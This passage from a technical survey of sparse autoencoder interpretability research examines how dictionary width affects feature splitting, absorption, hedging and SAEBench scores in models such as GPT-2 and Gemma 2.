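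Similar latents need different treatment because inserting them duplicates information already in the narrower dictionary. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, with a similarity above 0.7. This produced small groups, such as one narrow latent and the two wide latents it had split into. They then replaced the narrow latents in a group with the wide ones. Most swaps increased the error, but on average the error fell, and nearly all swaps lowered L0. So similar latents mainly provide a sparser description of information that the narrower dictionary already had. By inserting the novel latents and then swapping groups, the team could move gradually from each dictionary to the next wider one.

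Some of the apparent novelty could come from variation between training runs. As a control, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width and found that 94% of latents had a close match, so this variation explains few of the novel latents in GPT-2. It may explain more in wide dictionaries, where Paulo and Belrose found much less overlap between runs under a stricter matching rule.

The split also depends on the similarity threshold. When the team repeated the experiment with Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, a threshold of 0.4 separated helpful from harmful insertions better than 0.7. The percentage of novel latents is therefore hard to compare across models.

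### Splitting wide latents into narrower ones

Some groups in the stitching experiment linked one wide latent to several narrow ones, the reverse of splitting. The wide latent seemed to combine the narrow ones. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on another dictionary's decoder columns instead of a language model's activations. Each column of a 49,152-latent GPT-2 dictionary was one training example. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used four on average to reconstruct a column.

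The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposes into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposes into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check whether these decompositions are informative, the team gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for random guessing.

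The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar width. When the team replaced the meta-SAE's decoder columns with the closest columns from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction was only slightly worse. Many latents of the wide dictionary are therefore approximately sums of latents that a narrow dictionary would contain.

However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the wide dictionary's columns. The other 45% could be noise, or it could be specific to each concept, such as what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The experiment also does not show that the pieces are more fundamental than the latents they make up. One piece of the Einstein latent is "words that start with a capital E", which is useful for predicting text but is an odd component of the concept of a physicist.

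Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible units, so researchers should try several widths for each task. Their probing results support that advice. They trained probes on single GPT-2 latents for eight datasets, including ones labeled by review sentiment and text language, and found no consistent relationship between width and accuracy. In a second test, they removed up to 50 latents associated with one concept and measured whether classifiers for that concept failed while others kept working. The scores generally fell as width grew, though not at every step. They tested no dictionary wider than 98,304 latents, so neither result covers the widths at which Templeton and colleagues found latents for rare concepts.

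### Latents that tile a manifold

Both accounts of splitting treat concepts as separate items, but some concepts vary continuously or form a cycle. Leask and colleagues give the example of weekday names, whose representations in GPT-2 form a cycle. Such representations lie on a curve or surface called a feature manifold, which a dictionary can cover with any number of latents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked whether most of the extra latents in wide dictionaries cover feature manifolds.

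They treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. Feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and receives $n_i$ latents, which leave a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ whenever it is present. The loss counts both reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The best allocation solves

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \ldots} \; \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

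If a feature is either present or absent, one latent reconstructs it perfectly and a second adds nothing. The best allocation therefore gives one latent to each of the $N$ most frequent features, and each additional latent represents a new, rarer feature. This matches the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Added latents can divide a manifold more finely. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle. With a few latents, each one fired on a long arc. With 24, each fired on a shorter arc, which slightly lowered the total loss. The loss kept falling until the SAEs had dozens of latents, even though the circle was a single feature.

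To see when this crowds out other features, suppose that features become rarer according to $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that every feature has the loss $L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means that frequency drops quickly from one feature to the next, and a small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep reducing the loss on a manifold only slowly, without reaching a plateau. At the best allocation, one more latent is worth the same to every feature that has any. This condition gives

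$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, common manifolds take most of the latents, and the number of features found grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. The loss still follows a smooth power law, much like the one OpenAI fitted, so you could not detect the problem from the loss curve alone. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was a manifold, a dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

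The derivation assumes that each latent helps represent only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular directions. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real dictionaries violate both assumptions. They present evidence on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which mainly determine whether the result applies in practice.

To estimate $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On higher-dimensional hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05 in six to eight dimensions. But real features vary in intensity, which corresponds to points at different distances from the centre. When the researchers added this variation, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this the strongest argument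 that SAEs do not waste much width on manifolds in practice.

Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. They ranked the latents of Gemma Scope dictionaries by firing frequency, measured slopes of $-0.74$ and $-0.57$ on logarithmic axes, and inferred an $\alpha$ between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. But by their definition the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative, and their derivation does not allow that. Splitting also changes how often latents fire, so these slopes may be weak evidence about the features themselves.

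A more direct check is to look for latents whose decoder columns point in nearly the same direction, as they would have to if many latents lay on one low-dimensional manifold. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a similarity above 0.97. They investigated these neighbours in one dictionary, which had about 262,000 latents, and found that all of the neighbours were dead. An SAE for an image model had many more near-duplicates, but these could be redundant copies of a latent rather than latents that cover different parts of a manifold.

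Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, but newer evidence suggests that tiling is more common than their tests on artificial data indicate. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that individual latents respond to limited regions of a manifold and that only the whole group describes its shape. This supports tiling but does not show that a wider dictionary keeps adding tiles at the expense of rare concepts. A dozen latents covering one manifold would take up little of a million-latent dictionary, but a probe that used only one of them would still miss most of the concept.

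### The arithmetic of splitting

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that an SAE can score well on common evaluations while splitting one feature into several latents. The earlier example of French texts showed how much worse a probe can perform when ten latents replace one. The following calculation, also an illustration rather than a measurement, extends that example to other numbers of latents.

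Suppose a concept divides into $m$ latents that each fire on an equal share of its occurrences, never together and never on anything else. A probe that uses $k$ of them, with $k$ no larger than $m$, has a recall of $k/m$, meaning that it detects that fraction of the positive examples. These examples score above every negative one. The remaining positives score zero, like the negatives, and each tie counts as half in the AUC. The result is

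$$\text{AUC} = \frac{k}{m} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right) = \frac{1 + k/m}{2}.$$

With $m = 4$ and $k = 1$, the AUC is 0.625. The table shows other cases for the values of $k$ that SAEBench uses. The last row has the same number of latents as there are for San Francisco in the widest Claude dictionary, although those latents need not be equal or disjoint.

| Latents per concept | AUC, $k=1$ | AUC, $k=2$ | AUC, $k=5$ |
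|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.545 | 0.591 | 0.727 |

A small probe does close to its worst when the latents split the concept into equal, non-overlapping parts. If one of the four latents covered 70% of the occurrences, that latent alone would reach an AUC of 0.85. Latents that fire together would also help, because each would cover more of the concept. A wide dictionary may also keep a general latent alongside the specific ones. A single-latent probe then loses nothing unless the general latent stops firing on some cases, which is called absorption.

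The same arithmetic applies to suppressing a concept by steering. If four latents split the concept's occurrences equally, clamping one to zero leaves 75% of those occurrences untouched, and with eleven latents the figure rises to 91%. Removing the concept requires finding all of its latents, including any that fire too rarely to appear in the examples used for the search.

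## The first-letter experiments on absorption and hedging

A general latent keeps splitting from hurting a probe only if the latent fires whenever the concept is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested whether latents do this for the first letter of a word. Spelling gives every token an undisputed label. It also provides many small hierarchies, since "short" always starts with S but most words that start with S are not "short". The latent for a letter often failed to fire on some words that start with that letter, especially in wider dictionaries. Later work found a different error that is worst in narrow dictionaries.

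### Finding the latent for a letter

The main experiments use Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each prompt gives the model a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan" and "mirth", then asks for the first letter of another word, such as "dog". The researchers recorded the residual stream at that word and trained a probe on these activations for each of the 26 letters, holding out 20% of the tokens for testing. If the probe identifies the letter, the activation contains that information, so a latent that fails to activate on the same token shows a fault in the dictionary, not the model.

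To find the latent for a letter, they chose the one whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's direction. For each letter, one latent or at most a couple stood out. Choosing the latent with a k-sparse probe at $k = 1$ gave nearly identical results.

The team scored these latents by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. No dictionary's latents matched the raw-activation probe. Sparser dictionaries tended to have precise latents that missed many tokens, while denser dictionaries tended to have less precise latents that missed fewer.

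Some letters had more than one good latent. In one 16,000-latent dictionary, one latent fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Adding the second latent to a k-sparse probe raised F1 by about 0.08. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find.

### How absorption works in one latent

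A more troubling case came from a layer 3 dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. One of its latents fires on most tokens that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short", even though the raw-activation probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, a different latent fires that responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

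The "short" latent's decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. However, the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

To check whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers set one latent at a time to zero, keeping the reconstruction error in place, and measured

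$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l.$$

Here $g_l$ is the model's raw score for the letter $l$ as the next token, and $y$ is the correct letter. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered $m$ by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect below 0.5. When the team removed the S direction from the latent's decoder column before zeroing the latent, the effect was no longer significant. The "short" latent had therefore taken over representing the fact that the word starts with S, which is called feature absorption.

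Absorption is easy to miss when someone interprets a latent by looking at the texts where it fires most strongly. Those texts would all contain words that start with S, but they would not show which S word the latent fails to fire on.

### Absorption rates by width and L0

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter.

1. They train a probe on all the latents with a penalty on its weights, rank the latents by weight, and build k-sparse probes with increasing $k$. A latent counts as one of the letter's main latents if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
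2. They collect the tokens that the raw-activation probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, they sample 200 at random.
3. On each of these tokens, they estimate how much $m$ would fall if they set each latent to zero.
4. They count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

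The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of positive tokens that the raw-activation probe classifies correctly. Because step 1 allows several main latents, harmless splits, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L, do not count as absorption.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested. The rate was higher in dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and it rose as L0 fell. They plotted the rates without giving numbers, but Shi and colleagues put the highest averages at about 0.35. At that rate, a letter's main latents detect at most 65% of the tokens that the raw-activation probe gets right. Even with no false positives, the AUC on those tokens could not exceed 0.825.

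Undertraining probably explains little of the difference between the two widths, because the wider dictionaries were trained for longer, by nearly as much as Gao and colleagues' estimates call for. The team also found absorption outside Gemma Scope, in dictionaries that they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK ones.

The rate is less certain. Chanin and colleagues consider it an underestimate because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or a main latent still fires weakly. Shi and colleagues object that the procedure relies on three hand-set thresholds and has no estimate of false positives, although Chanin and colleagues report that a broad range of thresholds would work about as well. The procedure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt,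 so zeroing latents at the word has little effect.

The experiments tested only two widths and one spelling task, which is a narrow basis for a general rule. Absorption rates also varied widely between letters. A dictionary might absorb topics or sentiments less, because they may have fewer common subtypes than a letter has words.

### Why training rewards absorption

A small example shows why an SAE learns to absorb. Let $u$ be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and $v$ the direction of a child feature, such as "short". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The child never occurs without the parent. The activation is $u$ on the 20% of tokens where the parent occurs alone, $u + v$ on the 5% where both occur, and zero on the rest.

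One dictionary has a latent with decoder column $u$ and another with column $v$. On tokens with both features, both latents fire at strength 1. The sparsity penalty, which is the average sum of the latents' activations, is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30.$$

A dictionary with absorption keeps the column $u$ for the parent but gives the child latent the column $u + v$. The child latent can then reconstruct $u + v$ by itself, and the parent latent stays silent. The penalty becomes

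$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.25.$$

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. The parent appears in 25% of all tokens, but the favoured dictionary's parent latent fires on only 20% of all tokens, each containing the parent. Its recall therefore falls from 100% to 80%, and its AUC from 1 to 0.9.

The encoder can easily produce this gap. If the parent latent's encoder direction is $u - v$, its value is 1 when the activation is $u$, and 0 when the activation is $u + v$. Training can also reach this solution gradually. In their proof, Chanin and colleagues use an encoder direction of $u - \delta v$ for the parent and a decoder column of $v + \delta u$ for the child, where $\delta$ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, and the penalty falls steadily:

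$$0.20 + 0.05\,(2 - \delta).$$

The parent latent still fires at strength $1 - \delta$ on tokens with the child, so in this noiseless example a probe that uses the parent latent keeps an AUC of 1 until absorption is complete ($\delta = 1$). In a real model, noise would make weak activations less useful.

The same pattern appears when SAEs train on artificial data. Chanin and colleagues used four perpendicular features, with one pair at exactly the frequencies in the example. The parent's latent stopped firing when the child was present, and the child's decoder column became the sum of both features' directions. When all four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one correctly. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. A BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption, even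 though it has no sparsity penalty. Because the number of active latents is fixed, representing both features with one latent leaves room for another that can lower the reconstruction error.

### More children, lower recall

Width matters because a child must have its own latent before that latent can absorb anything. Suppose the parent still occurs on 25% of tokens but has up to five children, each occurring on 5% of tokens, with no two occurring together. The table shows what happens as the dictionary widens and more of the children get their own latents.

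| Children with a latent | Penalty without absorption | Penalty with absorption | Parent latent's recall | Parent latent's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 40% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.5 |

The first row leaves out the children's own directions, which a dictionary without latents for them cannot reconstruct separately. In the last row, the parent latent never fires, so the concept has split completely. Partial absorption is harder to notice than a complete split because the parent latent still seems to represent the whole concept.

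Child features in real data differ in frequency. A wider dictionary adds latents for increasingly rare words, so each new latent usually reduces the parent latent's recall by less than the one before. A probe can recover the missing cases by including the child latents, but the largest SAEBench probes use only five latents, and far more than five words start with a given letter.

Absorption harms steering in a different way. It leaves the parent's decoder column unchanged in this example, so adding that column still writes only the parent feature. But clamping the parent latent to zero does nothing on tokens with the child feature, because the latent is already zero there. Adding the child's column also writes the parent feature as a side effect.

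In a related edit on Gemma, Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and set another letter's latent to its average activation on words that start with that other letter. With the best dictionaries, from layers 7 to 9, the edit often changed the model's answer, but it worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Edits worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, which is consistent with the higher F1 scores of the narrower dictionaries' latents. Absorption could explain both results, but the team did not report whether the tokens the edit failed to change were the absorbed ones.

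### What the proof leaves open

The proof compares solutions within a single family, and Shi and colleagues point out that it does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. It also assumes perpendicular features of constant strength and places no limit on the length of decoder columns. That last assumption could matter, because a longer column lets a latent fire less strongly for the same reconstruction. In the example, the child's column $u + v$ has length 1.41. If every column must have length 1, the child latent has to fire at 1.41, and the penalty with absorption becomes

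$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1.41 = 0.271.$$

This is still below 0.30. It is also the lowest penalty possible with perfect reconstruction and no bias terms, because columns of length 1 cannot add up to a vector of length 1.41 unless their activations sum to at least 1.41.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general result for dictionaries whose columns have length 1 and that no small change would improve. In such a dictionary, no latent can fire only while another fires, unless the two point in the same direction. A latent for "labrador" therefore cannot coexist with one for "dog" that fires on every dog. Training must either replace the general latent with specific ones or stop it from firing on labradors. On this view, absorption is a form of splitting in which the general latent comes to represent only the remaining cases.

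Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 small dictionary and found no violations of his condition on text like its training data. He found violations on French, German and code, where some latents that normally fire independently fired only together with another. A dictionary's hierarchies therefore depend partly on the text. His theory assumes that training can choose the best latent activations for each input, without the limits of a real encoder. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it rules out some dictionaries without identifying the one that training will find.

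Neither argument is enough to predict how much absorption a given width will produce, because that depends on how many child features the model represents, how often they occur and which of them get latents. It may also depend on the training method. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues attribute splitting and absorption to inconsistent use of latents across inputs, and propose an extra training term that encourages consistency.

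### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Extra latents make absorption possible, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow dictionaries have a different problem, called feature hedging. When a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of one feature into the latent for the other.

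The parent and child from the earlier example also show how hedging works. Suppose the dictionary has only one latent. Its direction $d$ has length 1 and lies at an angle $\theta$ from the parent's direction $u$ towards the child's direction $v$. If the encoder uses the same direction and there are no bias terms, the average reconstruction error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.30 - 0.20\cos^2\theta - 0.05\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2.$$

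A latent that represents only the parent has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $\theta$ is about 13 degrees, which makes the child's share of the direction 0.24 times the parent's. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on features with these frequencies, the child's share was about a quarter of the parent's, close to the calculated value. Training an SAE with two latents on the same data leads to absorption.

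A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the latent fires no more often than before. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. In another test, the second feature occurred in 20% of samples that contained the first feature and 10% of those that did not. The latent mixed the two at a low sparsity penalty but not at a high one. With these percentages reversed, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not correct this. In both tests, an SAE with two latents recovered the features correctly, so the narrow width caused the hedging.

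Hedging affects both the encoder and the decoder. A latent that mixes in a positively correlated feature may fire when only that feature is present, which gives a probe false positives. Steering with the latent's decoder column also adds some of the correlated feature. In the example, a steering strength of 10 adds about 2.3 units of the child's direction. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging and absorption are among the main reasons SAEs do worse than supervised methods, but they did not measure how much of the gap each explains.

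### Measuring hedging by adding latents

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the existing latent.

They trained a dictionary on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the additions, so that extra training alone could not explain a difference. For each of the $L$ original latents, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between its decoder columns in the two final dictionaries. The hedging degree is

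$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big).$$

The first term is the length of $\delta_i$'s projection onto the span of the new latents' columns. The second is the same quantity for 64 random columns, which accounts for chance overlap. The measure uses only decoder columns because, in the artificial examples, absorption changes a parent's encoder but not its decoder.

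In one example, the team added a single latent to a dictionary with 8,192 latents for Gemma 2 2B. The new latent came to fire on links to stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for such links.

Across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 and below. It fell as dictionaries widened but did not reach zero at any width. BatchTopK dictionaries had more hedging than those with an L1 penalty. Very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK dictionaries, but width had a much larger effect.

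The measure may exaggerate the effect of width. Adding 64 latents enlarges a 128-latent dictionary by half but a 65,536-latent dictionary by only 0.1%. If each new latent affects only a few related latents, the average change over all the original latents falls with width, even if those few change as much as they would in a narrow dictionary. The random baseline may also be too low. New latents learn directions that are common in the activations, and changes to existing latents are probably in similar directions, so some overlap would be likely even without hedging. The experiments on artificial data are stronger evidence that narrow width causes mixing, because the correct features are known.

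Shi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a language model may itself merge correlated features. A latent that combines them would then describe the model accurately. An experimenter who wants to detect or steer only one of the features would still have a problem, but the dictionary would not have caused it.

### Choosing between the two errors

A single dictionary can have both absorption and hedging, since absorption was already present at 16,000 latents and the hedging degree was still above zero at 65,536. The two measures have different units, so they cannot be added to find the width with the least total error. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off because their inner prefixes act as narrow dictionaries, which reduce absorption but increase hedging.

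The best width depends on the concept. Extra latents can hurt when a broad concept has many common subtypes, as a first letter does, because a subtype's latent can fire in place of the general one. They are more likely to help when a concept shares a latent with something correlated, as stylesheet links do with the "rel" attribute. So neither the narrowest nor the widest available dictionary is a good default.

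## SAEBench at 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents

SAEBench applies eight tests to dictionaries of three widths. Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better, and their latents are easier to describe. In most designs, however, concepts become harder to remove by switching off a few latents as width grows. The Matryoshka SAE, which trains several nested dictionaries at once, largely avoids this problem.

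### The dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents on a middle layer of each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Gemma's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so its dictionaries have expansion factors of about 1.8, 7 and 28. For each model and width, they trained seven kinds of SAE at six L0 targets. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a total of 252 dictionaries.

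The seven kinds of SAE are ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and a Matryoshka SAE that uses BatchTopK. The Gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. P-anneal changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training.

SAEBench summarises the effect of width by averaging each score over the dictionaries with an L0 between 40 and 200. Only the TopK variants, including Matryoshka, set L0 directly, so differences in sparsity could explain some of the change in the other designs' averages as width increases.

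### Tests that intervene on latents

Four of the eight tests change latents and measure the effect. One of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR), uses short biographies labelled by gender and profession, such as professor or nurse, and product reviews labelled by category and sentiment.

1. The researchers train a linear classifier on activations from male professors and female nurses only. The classifier learns to use gender as well as profession.
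2. They train a second probe to detect gender and select the $n$ latents that contribute most to it.
3. They set those latents to zero, keeping the reconstruction error in place.
4. They run the first classifier on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses.

If the $n$ latents carry all the information about gender and nothing else, the classifier has only profession left to use. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

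$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the removal, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 60%, 74% and 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4.

SCR scores depend heavily on the number of latents removed. The website Neuronpedia publishes SAEBench scores for individual dictionaries, including a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents (*gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*). That dictionary's SCR score rises from 0.13 with two latents removed to 0.41 with 50, then falls to 0.33 with 100, probably because the later removals also destroy information about profession. Karvonen and colleagues tried removing between 5 and 500 latents and based their main results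 on 20, few enough for a person to inspect.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The researchers train a probe for each class, remove the latents most relevant to class $i$, and measure how far the accuracy of every probe $j$ falls, from $A_j$ to $A_{i,j}$. Counting a fall as positive, the score is

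$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

In the same Gemma Scope dictionary, removing 500 latents lowers the intended probe's accuracy by 0.41 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.02, for a score of 0.39. Removing 20 latents gives a score of 0.06.

RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, the model should act as if Paris were in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy some of Tokyo's latent values into Paris's code, and let the model continue from the decoded result. They train a mask to choose which latents to copy. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others. A supervised method that learns its own directions scores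 0.87. Unlike SCR and TPP, RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error, because including it often lowered the score by about 0.02. A wide dictionary can therefore score higher on RAVEL simply by reconstructing better.

The unlearning test measures how well latents can be used to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. SAEBench discards latents that fire too often on Wikipedia text, takes the 10 or 20 remaining latents that fire most often on a biology corpus, and clamps each to a negative value whenever it fires. It repeats this with several settings and keeps those that preserve at least 99% of the model's accuracy on unrelated questions. The score reflects the lowest accuracy on biology questions among those settings.

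Zeroing latents is a stricter test than pushing them to a chosen value. Karvonen and colleagues note that steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, whereas zeroing removes the concept only if the experimenter has found all of its latents. A poor SCR score therefore suggests that suppressing a concept may be difficult, but it provides little evidence about steering by adding a decoder column.

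### Scores by width

The table gives the direction of change for the four tests with the clearest trends. The last column covers the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Karvonen and colleagues evaluated at three layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

| Test | Most designs, 4,096 to 65,536 latents | Matryoshka, same widths | Gemma Scope, 16,384 to about 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Improves | Improves | Improves |
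| Automated interpretability | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Absorption | Worsens | Worsens slightly | Worsens |
| SCR | Worsens | Generally improves | Worsens |

Loss recovered, the measure on which OpenAI's widest dictionary scored 98.2%, leaves little room for improvement. For the Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents, the model's loss is 2.94 with the original activation, 3.05 with the reconstruction and 12.44 with the activation zeroed. This gives a score of 0.988, so a wider dictionary could add at most 0.012.

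For automated interpretability, GPT-4o-mini writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate it. Karvonen and colleagues test 1,000 living latents per dictionary. Scores generally rise with width in every design. Feature splitting alone could produce this rise, as with OpenAI's token patterns.

SAEBench's absorption test modifies the first-letter experiment. It measures how much of a letter's direction comes from latents other than the main ones, so it also counts partial absorption. An error in an early release suggests that the number of live latents matters more than the nominal width. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported unusually little absorption in ReLU dictionaries. After they improved the training method, ReLU dictionaries had the most absorption of any design. They concluded that absorption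 had been low in the first set because many of its latents were dead.

One-latent probing scores change much less. Karvonen and colleagues tested 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets and found that scores fell in a narrow range across SAE designs, widths and sparsities. Every SAE scored clearly above 0.65, the accuracy of the best single coordinate of Gemma's residual stream. Wider dictionaries were strictly worse for probing in early layers of Gemma 2 2B, but results were mixed in later layers.

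TPP scores also fell with width in Gemma Scope. Unlearning scores depended more on layer than on width, and were near zero at the last layer tested in each model regardless of width. SAEBench describes no separate width trend for RAVEL in its own dictionaries. RAVEL scores generally improved with higher L0.

Karvonen and colleagues present their width results as graphs, but scores from two sources show roughly how large the changes are. Neuronpedia has a page for the dictionary with 16,384 latents, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, includes the standard Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,536 latents for the same layer. The two dictionaries have similar L0 values, about 80 for the narrower one and, according to Neuronpedia, 72 for the wider one. Chanin ran each test five times with different random seeds and calculated how large the gap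 between two single scores must be to exceed the test's noise.

| Test | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.28 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.34 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.14 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.39 | 0.345 | 0.039 |
| Probe accuracy, $k=1$ | 0.76 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
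| Probe accuracy, $k=5$ | 0.88 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.83 | 0.839 | 0.016 |

The clearest change is in SCR with 10 latents removed, where the wider dictionary scores more than a third lower. Five-latent probing falls by about three points, a small drop but more than twice the noise threshold. The drop in one-latent probing barely exceeds its threshold, and the gain in interpretability is below its threshold. The comparison covers only two dictionaries, possibly scored with different versions of the benchmark, and Chanin's thresholds do not cover variation between training runs.

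### How the Matryoshka loss works

An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation only with its full dictionary, so a general latent can stay inactive on some inputs it should cover if a more specific latent covers them. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) addresses this by training the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest. For Gemma 2 2B, the paper uses a dictionary of 65,536 latents with five nested prefixes.

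1. The encoder calculates all the latents once, and BatchTopK chooses which of them stay active.
2. The decoder adds up the contributions of the first 2,048 latents, and the training code records the squared error of this partial reconstruction.
3. The decoder adds the contributions of the next 4,096 latents, which brings the prefix to 6,144, and the code records the error again. It repeats this at 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.
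4. The loss is the sum of the five errors, with equal weights, plus the auxiliary term for dead latents that OpenAI introduced.

If $m_1, \ldots, m_5$ are the prefix sizes and $c$ is the weight of the auxiliary term, the loss is

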